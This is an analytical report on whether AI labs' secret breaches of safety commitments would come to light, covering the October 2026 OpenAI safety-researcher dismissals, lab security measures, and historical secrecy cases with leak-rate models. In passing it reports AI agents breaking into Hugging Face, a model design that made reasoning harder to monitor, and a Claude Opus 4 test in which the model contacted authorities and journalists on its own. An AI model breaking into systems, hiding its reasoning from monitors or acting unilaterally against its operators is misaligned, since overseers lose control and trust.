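### Could staff report a breach without revealing secrets?

Labs could agree, or a law could provide, that no contract or trade-secret claim prevents current or former employees from saying which commitment their lab broke, when, and by how much. The exception would be narrow, and employees would still have to keep quiet about how the lab builds its models. The signers of the 2024 letter accepted a similar limit when they asked for open criticism that protected trade secrets. The Institute suggests that labs might object less if the law protected only reports to a designated government office, but then a rival might never hear about the breach.

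How well the exception works depends on the commitment.

| Commitment | What an employee could disclose | What else this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test for three months | Testing lasted three weeks | Roughly how fast the lab can release a model |
| Stay under a computing limit | The training run exceeded the limit | The model's minimum size |
| Never train a model to tidy up its written reasoning | The lab did so | Part of the training method |
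| Protect the model's files from theft | The defences fall short of the promised standard | That the lab may be an easy target |

The testing promise is the easiest to deal with. A rival would learn something about the lab's pace, but it could learn nearly as much from the lab's public release dates. With the computing limit, the employee could say only that the run was over the limit, without giving the exact amount. She should probably report a security failure only to the government or the board until the lab has fixed it.

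A breach of the promise about written reasoning is harder to report without revealing the method, because using the method is what breaks the promise. OpenAI partly separated the two when its safety overview disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor but left out recurrent depth. An employee could have said the same without revealing the technique. But outside researchers wanted to know the technique so they could work out whether later models would be even harder to monitor. If OpenAI had set a numerical limit on how far monitoring could decline, the decline alone would have shown that OpenAI had crossed it, but would not have explained why.

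Labs may also disagree about what counts as a trade secret. xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data, arguing that even a summary would give away trade secrets. *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (Weld, 2026) reports that the trial court refused to suspend the law and that California asked an appeals court in July to uphold that decision. A company that takes xAI's position might well also object to its staff giving a summary of its compliance.

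It is harder to prove a breach without revealing secrets than to describe one. The evaluator can say "three weeks" without revealing anything technical, but her old lab can deny it. To prove it, she would need something like the testing log, which might also contain the model's scores, the dangerous questions the testers asked and the names of unreleased products. She could black out most of the log, but the more she removes, the more easily the lab can claim that the missing parts would change the conclusion.

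She could instead show the full log to someone both labs trust, who would tell the rival only whether testing lasted three months. The labs would have to choose that person, and agree on what he could see, before either had anything to hide.

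## How do security clampdowns change who knows and who talks?

AI labs increasingly restrict what their own staff can find out, mostly because they fear theft, and they investigate people they suspect of talking. Both measures weaken informal verification, even when a lab has good reasons for them. For example, the evaluator could not have told anyone about the three-week test if her lab had kept the schedule from her.

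*Compartmentalisation* means restricting knowledge of a project to those who need it for their work. It reduces the number of potential witnesses and makes leak investigations more frightening for those who remain. Suppose a newspaper reports that a lab cut its testing short. If forty people knew, the lab may never find the source. If only five knew, each of them can expect the security team to question them that week. Someone who would have spoken as one of forty may keep quiet as one of five, so the chance of a leak can fall proportionally more than the number of witnesses.

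Compartmentalisation also means fewer employees know both what the lab promised and what it did, so more of the people who see a breach will fail to recognise it.

### Why labs lock things down

A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, use any hacking ability it has, and retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the lab cannot switch the copy off. A lab's rivals therefore have reason to want its security to be good, and some safety commitments are promises to prevent this kind of theft.

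Employees are an obvious risk. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted in January 2026, was secretly working for two technology companies based in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In October 2026, federal authorities arrested OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, who prosecutors say hid a recording device inside a television in a conference room that executives used. ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* reported that OpenAI had found no evidence that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. It is unclear whether the device recorded anything, and the charge remains unproven.

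A lab can protect its weights without limiting what its staff know. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights and requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. Such rules make it hard to steal a very large file, but they don't stop an employee from knowing, for example, that a test lasted three weeks, or from telling someone.

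Ideas are harder to protect because employees carry them in their heads. A lab can only share them with fewer people and deter those people from talking. Both measures also make it less likely that news of a broken promise gets out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic restrict

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites a July 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and was vetting staff more thoroughly. The company had sped up these measures after the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a competing model in January. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had copied its models by *distillation*, or training one model on the answers of another.

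*Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* (McKay) lists fingerprint scanners at the company's offices, computers that never connect to the internet, and a policy called "information tenting". The policy limited which employees could see sensitive algorithms or discuss certain projects in shared spaces. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI had already used the policy while developing o1, its first reasoning model.

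Tents would do little against distillation, since anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. They also did not keep o1 secret, as Reuters reported on the project, then code-named Strawberry, in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released it. But Reuters's source said that how Strawberry worked was a tightly kept secret even inside the company. The restrictions seem to have hidden the method better than the project's existence, which would make it harder for a rival to check a promise about training methods. Methods can still leak, though, since the leak about Astra's design came more than a year after the Financial Times described the clampdown.

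Anthropic also guards its model designs closely. In October 2026 it agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, "employee-like access" to its systems. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in categories it said had a high risk of leaking, such as "model architectures". If Anthropic promised not to adopt a design that hides a model's reasoning, METR's staff might be unable to confirm that it had kept the promise. Outsiders know less about how Google, Meta and xAI divide knowledge among their staff.

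These security measures affect witnesses differently.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | Effect on who knows | Effect on who talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying model weights | The model's files | Little | Little |
| Compartmentalised projects | Methods and plans | Fewer people learn of a breach | Each of them is easier to identify |
| Access logging | Files, methods and plans | Little at first | The lab can list everyone who opened a document |
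| Staff vetting | Files, methods and plans | Some people never get access | People who seem likely to talk may not get the job |
| Leak investigations and dismissals | Methods and plans | The lab may narrow access afterwards | Talking can cost a career |

Labs publish little about what they log, but the case against Alfozan suggests how much investigators can reconstruct. Prosecutors cite security footage, his searches in a workplace tool for meeting rooms and schedules, and questions that someone typed into a chatbot account associated with his spouse. A company looking for the source of a news story would have its own camera footage and search records, though not access to a spouse's account.

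OpenAI had fired researchers over alleged leaks before, dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers (Riley 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). He had also warned the board about security, and the blogger thezvi finds his claim that OpenAI used the document as a pretext credible. If that is right, OpenAI punished an employee for asking for tighter security.

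### The dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led the 2025 position paper that urged labs to preserve their ability to monitor chains of thought, and Jasmine Wang co-wrote it. By summer 2026 all three worked on safety at OpenAI and wanted the whole industry to make a firmer commitment.

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it to Greenblatt.

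Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which the company had allowed to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He argued internally that METR needed more access, while Mia Glaese, who leads safety research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help it read the agents' logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, the encrypted app.

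When The Information published its story about Astra on 1 September, two of the three researchers were in touch with an outsider who opposed the kind of design the story described. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks and called in the three researchers and some other employees. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny being its source.

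After checking their phones, OpenAI dismissed all three at simultaneous meetings. They say it gave them different reasons.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason the researcher was given | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Contact with METR on the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and a proposed industry commitment on monitorability | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
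| Jasmine Wang | Safety research, and a campaign to slow AI development | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove the access |

In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him its reason verbally but did not say which messages were at fault. He wrote that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang gave the most detailed explanation, saying that her phone mixed the executive's inbox with her own, that she opened a sensitive email by mistake, and that she told the executive within minutes.

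On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models monitorable, and let its safety researchers continue talking openly with outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time".

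OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that Financial Express reproduced in full. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter about monitorability, said many OpenAI researchers already worked with outside safety organisations, and declined to argue over the individual cases in public.

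### What is still unknown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. It told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. If both statements are true, OpenAI has not disclosed some of the conduct behind the dismissals.

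OpenAI may have a good reason not to explain publicly. An employer can be right to keep personnel matters private, and a full explanation might reveal the information it wanted to protect. According to Riley, OpenAI also told CBS News that its safety teams see sensitive work that requires deep trust. But the company could have given the researchers a private written explanation, and they say it never did. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns.

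The AI newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that a company that had retaliated against its critics would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI's denial is weak evidence. Denials of leaking don't settle the matter either, because a researcher who had leaked something would also have reasons to deny it.

According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni wrote that part of him hoped for a less sinister explanation. The dismissals might have been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" after an exhausting summer. The timing makes this easier to believe, because OpenAI's security team found the recording device in an executive conference room in late September, around the time it was questioning the researchers. Nothing connects the two cases, but the discovery might well have led the company to judge an employee's disappearing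 messages more harshly than it would have in June.

The House Democrats who wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. According to Constantin, the letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face break-in. The executives answered that tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI did not mention those warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar.

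Outsiders have disclosed some of the labs' safety incidents. Hugging Face announced its own break-in, and outside researchers exposed the agents on the German wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, therefore goes too far in concluding that for now labs alone decide what the public learns about such incidents. The conclusion is closer to the truth for dismissals because the company holds most of the evidence, though a court might obtain more of it. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the dismissals become relevant to that case, the state could ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over its records.

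### Did the dismissals silence anyone?

Before the dismissals, some OpenAI employees criticised the company under their own names. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and she guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of staff at the leading labs. For an employee, signing a petition with over a thousand colleagues is much less risky than telling an outsider something that only five people know.

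The researchers' letter predicted that OpenAI's staff would now be afraid to speak, as did several former employees whom thezvi quotes. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened "to tell the auditors what's really going on". These predictions are plausible, but they are not evidence that anyone has stayed silent.

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were "afraid to talk to third parties now". This is some evidence, but it is a second-hand report from someone in a dispute with the company, and he did not say how many colleagues he meant. thezvi observed that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the dismissals. Fear could explain their silence, but so could legal advice or sympathy for the company.

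The best evidence against a general silence is Axios's November report, for which more than two dozen sources described fears about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some insiders argued for an end to new training, according to IBTimes UK. However, Axios did not say how many of its sources worked at OpenAI, or whether more would have talked if the company had not dismissed anyone. A source who describes a general fear to a reporter is much harder to identify than one who reveals the length of a particular test.

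The dismissals may have affected how employees raise concerns more than whether they do. OpenAI said it had punished the three for mishandling information, and at least two of them heard that contact with outside safety organisations was part of the problem. An employee with a concern might conclude that it is safer to speak to a reporter anonymously than to an auditor by name. That would be worse for a rival lab, because an auditor may be able to check the records and a reporter usually cannot. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for working with outside organisations, which would reduce this risk with few drawbacks.

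OpenAI's later arrangements with outside assessors give staff another reason for caution. On 12 September Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. The assessors may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore could not report a broken promise to the assessors without the company knowing that she was talking to them.

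Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has refused. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that there are no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The dismissals also freed Balesni to describe how the terms took shape. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had heard outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that what they were discussing was "not even close" to what Altman had promised. A current employee would have taken a serious risk by saying that, but Balesni said it about six weeks after he left, in response to OpenAI's announcement. When the three urged the company in October to keep its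 promise, they did not reveal how far the negotiations fell short, so the public learned the terms from OpenAI first.

### When AI agents do the work

A lab that hands research to AI agents may need fewer people on a project, and so have fewer who know about it, without keeping secrets from anyone. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems in May. In September it said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". This system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and decide what to study.

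Both companies produced these figures themselves, and both sell the models the figures describe. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Outsiders should therefore treat the figures as claims, though they can doubt the exact percentages and still believe that agents are doing more of the work.

How this affects the number of witnesses is less clear. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, ten on each of ten projects. If agents take over half the work, the lab could run twenty projects with five people on each, and every project would have half as many witnesses even though nobody had lost a job. Or it could keep ten people on each project and finish in half the time. Then just as many people would know about a breach, but they would have less time to notice it and speak up before the model came out. So far the leading labs' research staffs have been growing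 quickly, but the published figures don't show how many people work on each project.

Automation probably matters most for breaches that few people would have seen anyway. If a lab has promised never to train a model to tidy up its written reasoning, a researcher who wanted to break that promise might once have needed one colleague to review the code and another to help launch the training. Now she may be able to ask an agent to write the few lines of code, start the run and summarise the results. But an oversized training run would still have witnesses among the lab's suppliers and finance staff, however many agents worked on it.

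Agents leave records. Understanding AI notes that much of what investigators learned about the Hugging Face break-in came from reasoning the agents had written down. A lab that replaces employees with agents may therefore have fewer people who can talk but more logs that an auditor could read. However, the lab decides who sees the logs, and they will be less useful if future models write down less of their reasoning.

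An AI model might itself report wrongdoing. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described test scenarios in which the model found apparent evidence of serious fraud and tried to email the authorities and journalists. A rival could not rely on such reports, because a lab that wanted to hide a breach could train its models not to report it.

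## How long have other organisations kept violations secret?

AI labs are too young for anyone to know whether they can hide a broken promise for ten years, but companies and governments have hidden worse things for longer. Economists have estimated how much fraud by American companies goes undetected, and some once-secret programmes are now documented well enough to show who knew and why they kept quiet.

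### How much corporate fraud comes out

A company that misleads its investors usually needs some of its employees to stay silent. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They are described as alleged because the companies settled before any court reached a verdict. The three economists read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

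| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Reporters | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC, the financial regulator | 7% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six. The true share may be higher, because reporters may have got the credit for employees' secret tips. Famous whistleblowers can also get too much credit. Sherron Watkins is widely known as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues concluded that the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal exposed the fraud first.

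Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and these rewards are often available in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The economists found no evidence that the job protections Congress introduced in 2002 had any effect. Among the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. An AI researcher who reports that their lab broke a promise to a rival is like the employees outside healthcare, since there is no recovered money to share.

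Auditors also suffered for speaking up. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. But after a new professional standard in 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6% to 24%.

These figures cover only the frauds that came out. To estimate how many stayed hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts carefully. Reporters and short sellers also searched those companies for similar fraud.

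Suppose this extra attention uncovered old frauds at 9% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary attention uncovered them at 3% of other companies. If the two groups had cheated equally often, and the extra attention caught every fraud, then ordinary attention catches a third of frauds.

Those percentages are invented, but the real estimate was also about a third. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. The estimated share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny catches ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on what they counted as fraud. Their best estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came out. If that is only a third of the total, about 10% would have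 been committing it.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra attention caught all their frauds. The first assumption looks reasonable, because the clients scored no worse on eight measures of fraud from before the collapse. The second is probably false, but if some former clients got away with fraud, ordinary scrutiny catches even less than a third of frauds. The extra attention might also have exposed frauds that would have come out a little later anyway. In that case, the other companies should have had more old frauds left to find in the following years, but the two groups did not differ significantly between 2004 and 2006.

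These companies had yearly audits, a regulator that could demand documents, and investors who stood to profit from exposing them, yet about two-thirds of the frauds stayed hidden. A lab that secretly broke a promise to a competitor would have fewer people looking for the breach, unless the promise was also a legal duty.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. It came into force in 1975 without inspectors, so each country had to find out for itself whether the others were complying. The Soviet Union had signed it but was secretly expanding its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Estimates of its staff start at about 30,000, and some for the whole programme, including the military's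 laboratories, reach 60,000.

In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government said in 1980 that it suspected a weapons plant, but it could not prove this, and some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to tell the West about the Soviet biological weapons programme. He defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. The British and American governments then pressed Moscow mostly in private. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Later that year, its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and described it in more detail.

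People in the programme had strong reasons to stay silent. The KGB vetted and watched them, few could travel abroad, and a conviction for treason could carry the death penalty. Many knew only their own part of the work, or a cover story about vaccines and defence. Alibek later said he had also believed the Americans had a secret programme, until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991.

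Alibek's explanation matters for agreements between labs because an employee who thinks a rival is cheating may see her own lab's breach as self-defence. Her managers can encourage that suspicion without proving it, and the rival's staff may suspect her lab in the same way.

Pasechnik told the other side directly, which the whistleblower in San Francisco could not safely do. He could because Britain was willing to protect him. His case also shows how long a rival can keep such information private. For more than two years, the governments that knew most about the violation had diplomatic reasons not to publicise it.

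### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2008 Volkswagen began selling diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests, partly by checking whether the steering wheel was being turned. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. By 2015 the company had installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

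Researchers at West Virginia University were not looking for fraud when they discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had hired them to measure what diesel cars emitted in normal driving, and it expected the models sold in the US to do well. In 2013 the researchers put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW. The BMW generally met the standard, but both Volkswagens emitted far more than the law allowed.

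The team published its results in May 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults were to blame. In August 2015 one of its employees ignored his supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the software, and the company confessed the following month. By then the deception had lasted seven years since the first American sales. The insider spoke only after outsiders had found the evidence, much as insiders at OpenAI spoke to Reuters only after outsiders had found the agents on the German wiki.

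Nobody has established how many people at Volkswagen knew about the emissions-cheating software. According to the company's 2017 guilty plea, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted documents during the investigation, so the number was probably in the dozens or low hundreds. Engineers used the software because they couldn't build a marketable diesel engine that met American emissions limits. To expose it, the people who understood it best would have had to report their own work or their supervisors'. Germany also had no general law protecting whistleblowers until 2023.

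Anyone could discover Volkswagen's secret by renting one of its cars and measuring the exhaust, but many of an AI lab's secrets would be impossible to discover by testing its products. Outsiders can test a released model, for example, but they can't learn from that whether the lab tested it for three months or three weeks.

### How early did the early whistleblowers speak?

Theranos, a blood-testing company in Palo Alto, is a more hopeful example. It began testing patients at Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013, although its own device could not perform most tests reliably. Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw the problems in the laboratory, reported them internally, and left in April 2014. Shultz had also written to a New York state regulator under a false name. Both later helped John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal, who published his first story on the company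 in October 2015.

Theranos had been testing patients for two years by then. In the 30 whistleblower cases described earlier, continuing misconduct typically lasted longer, about three years. But Theranos may have been misleading investors for much longer than two years. In 2006 it dismissed its finance chief after he questioned whether its demonstrations were genuine, and he did not go public. Counting from 2006, the secret lasted nine years.

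Like an AI lab, Theranos was a secretive Californian company with confidentiality agreements, separate teams and many young employees who could find other jobs. Shultz and Cheung quit within months of seeing the problems. Leaving made it easier for them to talk, but talking was still risky. The company's lawyers pursued Shultz so hard that his parents spent more than $400,000 defending him.

In October 1986, The Sunday Times published an account and photographs of Israel's nuclear weapons work from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site. Historians believe that Israel had assembled its first bombs some 19 years earlier, around 1967, and American intelligence had concluded by the mid-1970s that it had them. Vanunu therefore added proof and detail. Israeli agents kidnapped him just before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

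### A formula for keeping secrets

These cases were chosen because they are famous, so the average time they stayed secret would mean little. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to use the number of people who know a secret to calculate how long it should last. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need too many people to stay quiet.

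Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, sets out the derivation in steps. Let p be the chance that one person reveals the secret in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that this person keeps it is 1 − p, and the chance that all N people keep it is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them reveals it that year is therefore:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks occur independently and that one is enough to expose everything. The chance of exposure within t years is then:

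L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

The hard part is estimating p. Grimes took three secrets that had been exposed and assumed that each had been at least 50% likely to come out by the time it did. From this, he calculated a minimum value of p for each.

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Minimum chance of a leak, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | About 1 in 244,000 |
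| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | About 1 in 238,000 |
| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | About 1 in 4,100 |

He used the lowest of these for his main results, to give the conspirators every advantage. The choice matters a great deal, because the highest rate is 60 times the lowest. Putting both into his formula gives these chances of exposure within five years:

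| People who know | At the PRISM rate | At the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 30,000 | 44% | 99% |

Both rates make a leak unlikely from the small groups that would know about a shortened test or a change in training methods. Grimes concluded that secrets probably last because few people know them, rather than because those people are unusually discreet. Ross also notes that such arguments do not rule out small conspiracies.

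The formula also has a flaw that affects large groups. Because φ can never exceed 1, the model allows at most one expected leak per unit of time, so the answer depends on the unit. In 2016 Grimes counted in years and found that a secret shared by 714,000 people would take 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), he used essentially the same leak rate but counted in weeks, and a group of about 887,000 needed only 45 weeks to reach the same chance. The second group was slightly larger, but most of the difference comes from the change of unit. For a few dozen people, the unit makes almost no difference. Five weeks after the first paper, Grimes also published a correction (Grimes, 2016) because two of its equations were wrong for groups whose size changes over time, but this did not affect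 his main conclusions.

A more basic objection is that all three secrets came out. As with press leaks, nobody can count the secrets that stayed hidden. This is one reason Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, doubts that conspiracies usually fail. If a hundred agencies had secrets like PRISM and only one leaked, Grimes would still have calculated p from that one, and his estimate would be much too high.

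Grimes accepts that this could bias his result, but replies that he deliberately overstated how many people knew. For PRISM, for example, he counted all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency. If only 300 of them knew, the leak rate per person would be 100 times higher. Overcounting lowers his estimate of the leak rate, which counteracts the first error, since that raises it. Grimes thinks the overcount has the larger effect, but he cannot show that from his data.

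His examples are also odd ones to treat as secrets. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for decades, so any doctor could have read about the untreated men. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst sent his superiors several hundred letters about bad forensic work before the scandal became public. People had disclosed both problems years before anyone stopped them. Hagen similarly argues that leaks often fail to convince experts or the press even when they are public.

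The Soviet programme gives a rough check on the model. If 30,000 people knew about it, the PRISM rate would give an even chance of exposure within six years and about an 80% chance within 14. The programme lasted 14 years before Pasechnik defected, which is unlikely under the model but possible. One case can't show that the rate is wrong, and many of the staff did not know they were violating a treaty. But a rate taken from an American agency may be too high for a police state, and the rate for an AI lab could differ from both.

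### How AI labs compare

| | Soviet programme | Volkswagen | Theranos | Leading AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff mobility | Almost none | Long careers at one company | High | High, often to a direct rival |
| Beliefs | Many thought the other side was cheating | Loyalty to the company | Faith in the product | Concern about safety, but also a wish to stay ahead |
| Penalty for talking | Prison or death | A ruined career | Lawsuits | Dismissal, lawsuits, sometimes the loss of valuable shares |
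| Secrecy | Cover stories and strict need-to-know | Few people understood the software | Confidentiality agreements and separate teams | Confidentiality agreements and growing compartmentalisation |
| Press attention | None at home | Heavy, but rarely about engine software | Heavy and mostly flattering until 2015 | Heavy and often critical |

Of the differences between AI labs and these earlier organisations, employee mobility most clearly makes exposure more likely. Pasechnik had to abandon his country to tell anyone, whereas an AI researcher, at least in California, can resign and join a competitor soon afterwards. The Theranos case suggests that people speak more freely once they have left, although Shultz and Cheung spoke to a reporter and to regulators rather than to a rival company.

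Press attention helps too, since an AI researcher can find a dozen reporters who will understand their story. But Theranos was famous for more than a year before any major newspaper seriously questioned its technology. Reporters had written about its founder and valuation, but few had asked to see the test results. A lab's testing schedule could also escape notice if few reporters ask about it.

AI lab employees who reveal violations face far milder penalties than people in the Soviet Union did. However, a senior AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares stands to lose more money than most people at Volkswagen or Theranos did.

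Employees' beliefs could make them more or less likely to expose a violation. Many people joined AI labs because they worried about the technology, and some have given up money or jobs to criticise their employers. Volkswagen's engineers had no comparable movement behind them. But some equally worried researchers think the world will be safer if their own lab stays ahead of less careful ones, or if American labs stay ahead of Chinese ones. They might excuse a secret breach for much the same reason Alibek excused his.

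AI labs are less secretive than weapons programmes, but they don't need such strict secrecy if only a few people have to know about a violation. Volkswagen hid its emissions-cheating software for years without a state's power to enforce secrecy, because the few employees who understood the software were responsible for it. A change to a lab's training methods could involve even fewer people, and outsiders would have no physical emissions to measure, as they did with Volkswagen's cars.

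## Would a secret breach come out soon enough to deter it?

If a lab secretly cuts its testing from three months to three weeks, its rival can't respond until it finds out. The *detection lag*, the time from the start of a breach until others learn of it, therefore matters as much as whether they ever do. Volkswagen's emissions cheating went undetected for seven years, which would be far too long for a lab whose rival releases a new model every few months.

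Nobody has measured how often lab employees disclose breaches, so the calculations below use illustrative numbers. They show which facts would be most useful to measure.

### How fast a secret gets out

Let n be the number of people who know about the breach, and let each of them disclose it at a yearly rate h. The chance that one person has stayed silent for t years is e^(−ht). If the insiders decide independently, the chance that all of them have stayed silent is that number multiplied by itself n times, or e^(−nht). The chance of exposure within t years is therefore:

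1 − e^(−nht)

Unlike Grimes's formula for conspiracies, this one gives the same answer in weeks as in years.

With h = 0.005, about one insider in 200 would disclose the breach in a given year.

| People who know | Exposed within 3 months | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22% | 63% | 99% | 1 year |
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 39% | 10 years |

Even with 200 witnesses, a lab that needs only three months of secrecy will probably keep its secret that long. h = 0.005 may also be too high, since it is about 20 times the highest rate that Grimes calculated from past scandals. At that highest rate, a secret known to 200 insiders would have a 5% chance of exposure in a year. AI researchers change jobs more easily than most of the people he counted, so their rate could well be higher than his, but nobody knows by how much.

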